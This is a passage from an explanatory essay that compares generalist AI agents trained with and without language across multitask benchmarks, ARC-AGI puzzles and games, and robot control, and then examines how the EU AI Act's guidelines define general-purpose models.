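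One difficulty for an algorithm that has to work everywhere is that a success may be worth 1 point in one game and 1,000 in another. Dreamer deals with this by predicting a compressed version of each reward:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

A reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 about 6.9, so the network never has to predict very large numbers. Techniques like this let Hafner and colleagues use the same settings for every task.

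But Dreamer starts every task with an untrained network, so $T$ must be 1. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a generalist agent should instead build reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to each task.

### One world model for 200 tasks

Newt comes closer to that ideal. It has a single world model for 200 tasks in ten domains, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and arcade games. Like Dreamer, it predicts how a compressed state will change, but it also plans by comparing possible sequences of actions in the model before it acts. Its planning can be quite accurate. Although it trained on predictions only three steps ahead, in most of eight tests it did almost as well when it planned up to 48 steps and carried them out without new observations.

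Newt's average score of 0.438 is far from mastery. In Atari and two other domains, Newt often did about as well as a simple network that only copied demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks within these domains are too different from one another, since many Atari games share little except the controls.

Newt also depended on specialists. To make exploration easier, Hansen and colleagues gave it 10 to 40 demonstrations of every training task. These came from 200 separate agents that had each practised one task for 5 million steps. Together they practised for a billion steps, ten times as many as Newt collected itself. Newt got no demonstrations of the 20 new tasks, so its success on them is real transfer, but the training behind that success includes the specialists' practice.

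Another agent, MR.Q, has since done better than Newt. It learns to predict what will happen, but the predictions only help it form a useful internal description of its situation, and it never uses them to plan. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the two agents after both practised 200 tasks for 10 million steps and then trained on 28 new ones.

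| Agent | Before practice | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Newt | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Newt needed 200,000 steps to reach a score that MR.Q reached in 100,000. MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks, a moderate advantage. What an agent transfers may therefore depend more on how it represents a situation than on whether it can plan. Both agents received the same written instructions, so neither learned without language.

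### A thousand games with one gamepad

NitroGen's tasks are more varied than Newt's, and it receives no instructions. But its training data is concentrated in a few kinds of game, with action role-playing games making up 35% of the hours and platform games 18%. Magne and colleagues first tested it without fine-tuning, on 30 tasks in ten games. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in games with fixed levels, which it might have memorised. This is evidence against pure memorisation of levels, but playing a new level of a familiar game requires only a little transfer.

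The stricter tests used two games that Magne and colleagues left out of training, one at a time. The average gain from earlier training was 10% in a dungeon game seen from above at an angle, and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game, which had many relatives in the training data. The kind of task also mattered. When data was scarce, the gains in the role-playing game were:

| Kind of task | Relative gain from earlier training |
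|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Finding the way | 25% |
| Tasks peculiar to the game | 5% |

This is roughly what we would expect if NitroGen had learned general habits of play, such as dodging an attack and then striking back. Such habits help in any game with enemies, but not with a mechanism found in only one game. However, the results come from only two games. NitroGen also chooses its next 16 actions from a single image, so it can't remember what it tried a minute ago or plan far ahead. Unlike AdA, it can't work out the rules of a new game by experimenting unless someone trains it further.

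### Working out the task from recent experience

Researchers have also extended AdA's kind of adaptation beyond a single world. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, an agent adapts to a task from a record of recent observations, actions and rewards, without changing its weights. The name comes from language models, which can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

*Vintix II* describes one of the broadest such agents. Its ten domains include driving, controlling two robot hands, and heating and cooling buildings. Each training example contained a shuffled record of experience from one task, a new observation, and the action a skilled demonstrator would take next. To predict that action, the network had to infer from the record what the task required. It received no text or instructions, so Vintix II fits the description of an agent without language better than Newt or NitroGen does.

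On the 46 held-out tasks, a score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the demonstrator. After seeing 2,500 steps by the demonstrator, Vintix II scored 102% in driving and 100% in ControlGym, a set of control problems. It scored 92% and 78% in two domains about managing energy in buildings, and lower in the other six domains. When it had to learn from its own attempts instead of a demonstration, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but worse with the robot hands and in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm.

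These impressive numbers have two possible explanations. Vintix II may adapt so well that it needs hardly any examples, or many of the new tasks may be so similar to old ones that its existing behaviour works without adaptation. In most domains, increasing the demonstration from 500 steps to 4,000 made little difference, which fits either explanation. The record does influence Vintix II's behaviour, because its choice of action becomes more definite as the record gets longer. Meta-World is more informative because longer demonstrations did help there. Vintix II evidently had something to learn about those tasks, and learned some of it without changing its weights.

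### The bundle of specialists

A sceptic could say that all these agents are just bundles of specialists. Gato learned mostly by copying agents that were each good at one task, and Newt's demonstrations came from 200 such agents. If someone put 200 programs in a box and added a switch that chose among them, we wouldn't call the box more intelligent than the programs inside it.

In principle, an agent that only stores separate skills would fail on tasks kept out of training, but it can do fairly well on a new task that resembles an old one. For example, a chess program could win some games of a slightly altered version of chess without learning anything. Beating an untrained network is therefore too easy a test of transfer. A better test would compare the agent with the best of its own stored skills, applied unchanged to the new task.

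In an experiment that comes close to this, Hansen and colleagues tested whether Newt could handle unfamiliar objects without any fine-tuning. They sometimes replaced the object's name in the instruction with "cube", a familiar but incorrect word.

| Instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Push, with the object's real name | 0.3% |
| Push, with "cube" | 21% |
| Pick up, with the object's real name | 10.5% |
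| Pick up, with "cube" | 0% |

The pushing results strongly suggest that Newt stores separate skills and often fails to select the right one. Its skill for pushing cubes worked on other objects about a fifth of the time, but Newt rarely used it unless the instruction contained the familiar word. In the picking-up tasks, the familiar word made Newt fail every time, so there it must have been doing something other than treating every object as a cube. Newt had seen only one fixed sentence for each of its 200 tasks, and Hansen and colleagues say its weak understanding of language limits how well it generalises. A small amount of language can therefore make an agent less flexible.

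Other results are harder to explain if an agent only stores separate skills. Gato learned to swing up a pole and to assemble parts better after training on all its tasks than after training only on tasks from the same simulator. If its skills were completely separate, experience with unrelated tasks shouldn't have helped. Training on all the tasks also meant training on more data, but the additional data came from other kinds of task, so any benefit from it would still be transfer.

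Finding separate clusters for different tasks inside a network doesn't show that the agent only stores many skills. MR.Q's internal representations form such clusters, yet it transfers better than Newt, so the separation evidently doesn't prevent an agent from reusing what it knows. Similarly, a person's memories of French and Spanish lessons may be quite distinct even though knowing French helps with Spanish.

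The best evidence that an agent does more than store separate skills is its ability to combine them in ways it has never practised. XLand's held-out games test this directly because they combine familiar conditions into new goals. The agent had never played capture the flag, but it had plenty of experience with fetching objects, placing them on floors and dealing with opponents, and it combined these skills well enough to play.

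Its designers gave it some help. They built a fact about goals into the network, namely that a player who may achieve either of two goals can expect to do at least as well as a player who may achieve only one:

$$V^*(g_1 \text{ or } g_2) \;\ge\; \max\big(V^*(g_1),\, V^*(g_2)\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the reward that the best possible player would expect. The network estimates how well the agent would do by pursuing each alternative alone, and concentrates on one if that looks better than pursuing the goal as a whole. So the agent didn't have to discover how to break up a goal containing "or", but it still had to learn everything about how to achieve the parts.

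### How new the new tasks are

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which is about agents that act through text, distinguishes new tasks in a familiar environment from new environments, which may have different situations, actions and rules. Most of the tests described here are closer to new tasks in a familiar environment, which is the easier kind.

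| Agent | Training | Test of transfer | What stayed the same | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 604 tasks | 4 tasks, with fine-tuning | Simulators | Text in training |
| XLand agent | About 700,000 games | 11,746 generated and 42 hand-written tasks | Body, physics, objects, types of condition | None |
| AdA | Generated tasks | 30 hand-written tasks | Much the same as for the XLand agent | None |
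| Newt | 200 tasks | 20 tasks, with fine-tuning | Domains, though some bodies were new | Written instructions |
| NitroGen | Over 1,000 games | 2 games, with fine-tuning | Gamepad, many conventions of action games | Image encoder trained with text |
| Vintix II | 209 tasks | 46 tasks | Domains, sensors and controls | None |

The word "domain" can make a test sound harder than it is. *One for All* (2026) reports that an in-context learner trained on one domain generalised to others, but its domains are single tasks for the robot arm in Meta-World. *Vintix II* counts the whole of Meta-World as one domain. The learner could place an object, place it behind a wall, put it on a shelf and slide a plate, but it could not press a button, which a person able to do the other tasks could also do. The four successful tasks shared the same best setting for one mathematical parameter of the method, while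 pressing a button needed a very different one. This suggests that researchers might be able to predict where transfer will fail.

Vintix II can't attempt a task from an entirely new domain. It has separate input and output modules for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls, so a robot with a different number of joints would have no module to connect to. The researchers recognise this as an unsolved limitation.

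A fair test would keep the agent's sensors and controls the same and change almost everything else, including the rules, the goals and the way objects behave. People keep the same eyes and hands when they take up tennis after years of chess. XLand keeps the sensors and controls the same but changes too little else. NitroGen's set-up comes closer, because one gamepad controls a thousand very different games, but so far its gains are largest in the parts of a new game that resemble other games.

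People also accumulate skills. Someone who learns a tenth card game learns it faster because of the other nine, and can usually still play them. Hansen and colleagues trained a separate copy of Newt for each new task, so they ended up with 20 agents rather than one agent with 220 skills. AdA loses what it has learned when it moves on to another task. An agent that learned a long series of very different games, could still play them all and needed less practice for each new one would be much harder to dismiss as a bundle of separate skills. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* tests something similar on a small scale, with 70 old tasks and ten new ones, but all 80 are simulated movement and robot control tasks.

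## Agents with and without language on the same tests

A fair comparison between language models and agents without language needs tasks that require no words. Grid puzzles and games without instructions meet this condition, and some robot tasks come close. But a language model usually also has a far bigger network, more data and a larger budget than the other agent, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their scores is due to language.

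### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's ARC has grown into a series of three tests. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. One of the examples in *Intelligence Analysis of Language Models* (2024) is a "denoising" puzzle, which involves cleaning up stray squares. A very small puzzle of this kind might include the following pair, where 0 is black, 2 is red and 3 is green:

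$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&2&2&2&0\\0&0&2&3&2&0\\0&0&2&2&2&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&2&2&2&0\\0&0&2&2&2&0\\0&0&2&2&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rule "give each stray square the colour of its surroundings" fits both changes, whereas "turn green squares black" fails because the green square inside the rectangle turns red. A solver needs some idea of what an object is, but doesn't need to know the word "rectangle".

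*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an average online worker solves 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, and that about 75% of the people who try an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle solve it.

### Small networks that refine their answers

Two very small models trained without any text did surprisingly well. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the first, which has 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples. Its designers modelled it on the brain, using two networks that update at different rates. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

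TRM starts with the puzzle $x$, a draft answer $y$ and some working notes $z$, which are lists of numbers, not words. It updates the notes several times and then uses them to revise the answer:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \;\;\text{(repeated } n \text{ times)}, \qquad\text{then}\qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

The same network, $f$, does both jobs. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), TRM repeats this cycle up to 16 times and can correct mistakes in its earlier drafts. In the denoising puzzle, for example, a first draft might turn both green squares black, and a later one might make the inner square red. Language models that reason step by step write their steps in words, but TRM shows that a network can work through intermediate steps without using words.

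TRM solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) had reported in May that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest language models, scored 53% and 3% on the same tests. The paper generally disregards scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, because a few lucky guesses can produce them. For a while, TRM, a network without language, scored higher than most language models on ARC-AGI-2 with less than 0.01% as many weights.

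Other researchers have since improved on TRM or matched it by different methods. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents a successor to TRM and compares it with the model from *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which also applies the same network repeatedly.

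| Network without language | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20–34% | about 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 40.3% | 2% (hidden puzzles) |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| Simpler TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The Universal Reasoning Model has twice as many layers as TRM and trained for twice as long, so its lead may not come from a better design.

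Language models now score much higher than all of these networks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry used a freely available language model and ran for 12 hours on four graphics cards without an internet connection. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69%. If its training included no text, this is by far the highest ARC-AGI-2 score reported here for a network without language, but it is less than half the score of the entry Frieder describes.

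### What produced the small networks' scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) soon after its release. The model scored 32% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*). The foundation then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little, since an ordinary network of similar size did almost as well. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training. Practice on other puzzles helped only slightly, and most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the particular puzzles in the test.

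The network never saw the final answers, so "memorising" here means training on the solved examples that come with each test puzzle, along with altered copies of them. A person taking the test studies the same examples, so this isn't cheating. But a person looks at them for a minute and then answers, while these networks need a new round of training. ARC Prize notes that all the important training for a particular task happens at test time.

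The network also receives a label for each puzzle and learns how to respond to that label. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved no puzzles when given a blank or random label instead of the correct one, even though the puzzles were unchanged. The trained network therefore can't infer the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from the puzzle alone. Its flexibility, like Dreamer's, comes from the training procedure.

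*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) found, however, that TRM performs much worse if it trains only on the test puzzles' examples. Another network, VARC, which treats the puzzles as images, remains competitive under the same conditions. TRM evidently learns something from other puzzles that helps with the test puzzles, though all of them are coloured grids.

These results are good evidence that finding a simple rule from examples doesn't require language. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, show that it doesn't require a neural network either. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle. It uses pattern detectors that its designers based on the kinds of knowledge people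 start with, and Chollet would count these detectors as built-in knowledge.

TRM's puzzle results are much weaker evidence of generality. TRM isn't an agent in the usual sense, because it never acts on anything outside its own calculations. Training the same kind of network on Sudoku and on mazes produces two separate solvers. A network that solves half of ARC-AGI-1 and can do nothing else is as narrow as a chess program, even if the puzzles were meant to measure general intelligence.

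### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in full in March 2026, suits this comparison better because the solver has to act. Each turn, it sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and chooses among a few moves or clicks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the lack of a stated goal one of the biggest hurdles. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the game FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover that the patterns are clues.

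Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than people who are new to the game. An agent that finds the solution after thousands of random clicks gets little credit.

In a preview contest in 2025, agents without language did best. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning with a type of network designed for images, and scored 12.58%. The agent that came third did no learning at all. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains how it works:

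1. It divides the picture into parts and guesses which ones are worth clicking, mainly from how much they stand out.
2. It records every screen it has seen and which action led from one screen to another.
3. It takes the shortest known route to an action it hasn't tried yet.

This method solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six games, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. It works roughly as a patient person might search a building, by marking every door. The result showed that those language models were bad at keeping track of what they had tried. But careful record-keeping isn't general intelligence, and the method would struggle in a game with too many possible screens to explore.

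### How language models caught up

Language models went from near zero to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months. Their results depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all models, while an adapted harness uses features of a particular company's models, such as keeping their reasoning from one move to the next.

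| Date (2026) | Language model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

Zeng and colleagues report the first two scores. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports both scores for GPT-6 Astra. The 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), while Faisal reported 81.2% for the same model in December. Faisal also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapted one.

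Differences this large between harnesses matter for the question about language because the model and its knowledge of English stay the same, and only its access to its own past reasoning changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol from letting it keep its reasoning and condense a long history. Much of what held language models back was therefore poor memory. The preview agent with its map of screens had a good memory but could hardly interpret what it remembered.

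Successful language models also rely on more than ordinary language. Frieder's agents use a few moves to test a guess about a game, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable bits of code in files. Zeng and colleagues' system has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. With Claude models, the system reached 99% on the public games. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces one of Astra's notes, which begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and is closer to a formal code than to English. But the models learned programming and note-taking from material that people wrote, much of it in ordinary language, so their success doesn't show that they could have succeeded without language.

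The preview contest is still the best-documented success for agents without language on this test. By mid-2026, according to ARC Prize, the leading contest entry was a small language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. StochasticGoose's preview score of 12.58% isn't strictly comparable with the later scores, because the games were different. Even so, agents without language have gone from first place in the preview to far behind, unless someone has built a much better one and not entered it.

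Language models' lead doesn't show that the games require language. People who enter a contest start with the most capable system available, which has been a language model since the middle of 2026. When few researchers attempt a test with agents that lack language, we learn little about how well those agents could do.

### Robots

Robot control should favour agents without language, since balancing and grasping don't depend on words. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on this kind of control. Each model wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts, then ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. It could carry over only the notes and code it had written during practice.

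| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The models did much better on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do than on tasks where it was handling awkward objects.

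The test included no agent without language for comparison. Many of the tasks would also need changes before such an agent could take part, because the model reads its goal in English. A picture of the box on the shelf could replace "carry the box to the shelf", but "add this number to the one on the abacus" would be harder to show in a picture.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026) reports its launch in November. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the developers tried it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, and its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the task. On Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of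 bins and put them in containers in the right order. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but DeepMind hasn't said how many attempts this figure covers. It also can't show what language contributed, because there was no version without language to compare it with.

Controllers without language mostly work at a lower level. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, which turns a target into motor signals for a humanoid robot. The target can be a pose for the head and hands, a set of joint angles, or a speed from a joystick. HOVER learned in simulation and then worked on a real robot without further training. It needs no words, but it doesn't decide what to do. A person or another system, possibly one that uses language, has to give it a target many times a second.

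Many robots now combine a language model with a controller that doesn't use language. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT Astra tidied an unfamiliar kitchen by choosing from a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Anthropic found in 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Language models are also slow. *Robot-Use Agents* lists the delay between their commands as a remaining weakness, which matters when a robot has to react quickly, such as when it starts to fall.

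RoboColiseum, a simulated test, comes closer to a direct comparison. The Chinese article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from 华尔街见闻, reports that four leading language models easily beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than a specialised controller called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. If Paimon's training involved no language, this would be a success for an agent without it. But many specialised controllers take verbal instructions, so the result may only show the value of practice with a robot.

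### Language, data and computing power

The systems in these comparisons differ in almost every way, including cost. Vakde spent 67 cents on training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that running GPT-6 Astra through the hidden games once cost $26,000, not counting what OpenAI spent to build it.

Let $S$ be a system's score. The subscript $L$ means that it trained on language and $N$ that it didn't, while "big" and "small" refer to its size, data and computing power. The gap between a large language model and a small network without language then has two parts:

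$$S_{L,\text{big}} - S_{N,\text{small}} = \underbrace{(S_{L,\text{big}} - S_{N,\text{big}})}_{\text{effect of language}} + \underbrace{(S_{N,\text{big}} - S_{N,\text{small}})}_{\text{effect of scale}}$$

On ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's system scored 87% and TRM 8%, a gap of 79 points. How much of that gap is due to language is unknown, because nobody has built a system without language that is as large as Frieder's. Language would account for 17 of the points if such a system scored 70%, and for 77 if it scored 10%.

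Scale can't fully explain every result, because TRM beat much larger language models on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. But TRM had trained specifically on that kind of puzzle, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language either.

### Adding language to the same agent

A better method is to train two copies of one agent and give language to only one of them. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues did this in *Tell me why!* (2022). Their agent saw several objects in a simulated room and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. This task is hard to learn from reward alone, because the right answer depends on how the objects compare with one another rather than on any fixed feature.

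After each choice, one group of agents received a reward and a sentence explaining why the choice was right or wrong, and they were trained to predict these sentences. They learned the task much better than agents that received only the reward. They had no explanations during testing, so language had changed what they learned in training.

In another experiment, the correct object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the reward which feature mattered. The explanations mentioned only one feature, and when the researchers later separated the features, the agents tended to choose by that one. In a third experiment, explanations helped agents learn to experiment by changing objects to find out which feature counted in the current round.

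These experiments show that language can help an agent detect relations and causes that it would otherwise miss, which fits Lupyan and colleagues' argument that words direct attention to useful categories. But the explanations came from a program that had access to the right answer, so they gave the agent extra information as well as words. A numerical code with the same information might have worked too.

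Two other studies separate language from its content more clearly. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022), Reid, Yamada and Gu trained a network on Wikipedia text before it learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games from recorded experience. It learned faster and often performed better than a network that started from scratch. It may have learned something about the world, or about reasoning, from the text.

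*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this by replacing Wikipedia with meaningless sequences of symbols generated by a simple random process. On the simulated robot tasks, brief training on these sequences helped at least as much as Wikipedia had. Training on Wikipedia therefore seems to have helped the earlier network mainly by giving its weights a better starting point, rather than by teaching it anything. An improvement after training on text isn't enough to prove that language was responsible. However, the networks were small by present standards, so a modern language model may still benefit from the content of its training text.

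Written task descriptions likewise helped Newt no more than task numbers did. On RoboColiseum, by contrast, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. After the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The words clearly made the difference here, although a person could have given the same hint by pointing.

An experiment to settle most of this would need at least three networks of the same size, with the same practice in games and the same amount of other data. That other data would be ordinary text for the first network, video without speech or writing for the second, and text unrelated to objects, space or games for the third. If only the network trained on ordinary text did well on new games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the benefit would probably come from what people have written about the world. If the network trained on unrelated text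 did equally well, the benefit would be more likely to come from the structure of language itself. If the network trained on video did as well as both, language would look much less important than it does from the present scores.

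## Why discussions of general intelligence centre on language models

Most people who discuss general intelligence treat language models as the main candidates, and so does European law. Some of their reasons concern what language makes possible, while others have more to do with how people happen to test AI systems, what data was available and what companies can sell.

### A legal definition

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer "general-purpose" AI models, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The definition doesn't mention language, but it also doesn't tell a company how to check whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore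 add a simpler criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with decimal numbers.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Every way of meeting the second condition involves language, as output or as input, so an agent without language can't meet it, however many tasks it can do.

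For a typical language model, the Commission estimates the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 600 million weights and 36 trillion tokens comes to about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$, just over the threshold. Gato had about 1.2 billion weights but trained on only about half a trillion tokens, which gives less than $4 \times 10^{21}$. So the criterion doesn't cover Gato either, although it can chat.

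The Commission chose this measure because companies can easily calculate it, but admits that it is an imperfect sign of generality. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, notes that the draft threshold was ten times lower. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of the smaller models it had based the draft on were academic or non-profit research projects, which the law wasn't meant to cover.

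The European Commission's criterion favours language on the grounds that models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." This is a claim of principle, but the criterion only requires the weaker claim that models with language usually do more than models without it. Generating language would then be good evidence that a model is general, though not what makes it general.

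According to the guidelines, the evidence can mislead. A model that only transcribes speech can meet both conditions, but it isn't general-purpose because it does just one thing. In another example, a model trained specifically for chess or video games using $10^{24}$ operations fails the second condition, and if it can do nothing else, that confirms it isn't general-purpose.

Under paragraph 20, a model that doesn't meet the criterion still counts as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A multi-task agent without language could therefore qualify. The case for NitroGen would be weak, because the chess example treats playing video games as a narrow set of tasks, and playing a thousand games may not change that. The case for Vintix II would be stronger, because it drives, moves robot hands and heats buildings.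 However, the Act also requires that other developers be able to build a general-purpose model into a variety of products, and even a very intelligent agent might not meet that requirement.

The criterion seems not to have changed since July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown at the end of July 2026, still gives the threshold as $10^{23}$. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes Mayer Brown describes mostly concern deadlines, high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, names GPT, Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of general-purpose AI.

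The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Measuring generality directly

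The Commission says it may eventually use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose a way to do this. They start with 14 abilities, including navigation, planning and sensorimotor interaction (sensing and moving), and select the four they consider most relevant:

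- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The method rates each test question on how much of each ability it demands. A model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When measuring one ability, the method leaves out questions that demand more of any other ability, to keep the others from affecting the result.

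In principle, this is fair to agents without language. Burden and colleagues say that tests should suit the kind of input and output a model was built for, including sensorimotor signals. An agent could therefore show through its movements that it can reason. Only the comprehension and expression ability looks hard for such agents to demonstrate, because its two parts are called verbal comprehension and verbal expression. However, the definitions of both parts also allow ideas in other formats.

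The four abilities that Burden and colleagues selected leave out most of what agents that learn without language do best. They explain that sensorimotor skill isn't needed for many of the demanding tasks "that we would associate with" general-purpose models. This reasoning is partly circular, because people associate those tasks with general-purpose models after years of using language models. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that another selection could be defensible and that progress in robotics could make movement more important. They intend the study to remain useful for only about two years.

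The recommended test also leans towards language. It uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and language models rate how demanding each question is. Researchers could apply the same method to tasks in simulated worlds, but they would first have to assemble the tasks and write new rules for rating them.

### Tests made of words

People used writing to test intelligence long before they tested machines. Pothos and Widdows point out that China's civil service examinations were entirely written. Britain adopted a similar system after the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, which proposed separating "mechanical" from "intellectual" labour and in practice equated intellectual labour with writing. Pothos and Widdows say that someone who could describe a broken boiler on paper and order the parts was considered more intelligent than the person who mended it.

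In 1950, Alan Turing proposed what he called the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose a teleprinter so that the machine's appearance and voice wouldn't matter, and he thought this separated physical from intellectual abilities. But the typed format also hides every kind of intelligence that can't be put into words, so a machine that could build a bridge but not describe one would lose.

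Turing accepted that the test could be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He answered that this needn't worry us if a machine passes. Passing is thus good evidence of intelligence, but failing shows little, especially about an agent that never learned to read. He also thought that work on machine intelligence could begin with something other than conversation. At the end of the paper, he suggested trying both starting with an abstract activity such as chess and giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English.

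Meanwhile, psychologists were developing tests without words. The US Army had used one alongside its verbal test in the First World War, for recruits who didn't speak English. According to Pothos and Widdows, the designers of later non-verbal tests assumed that verbal ability comes largely from education and so shouldn't count. Chollet eventually followed this example in AI, but most AI researchers used text, partly because they were building systems to handle it.

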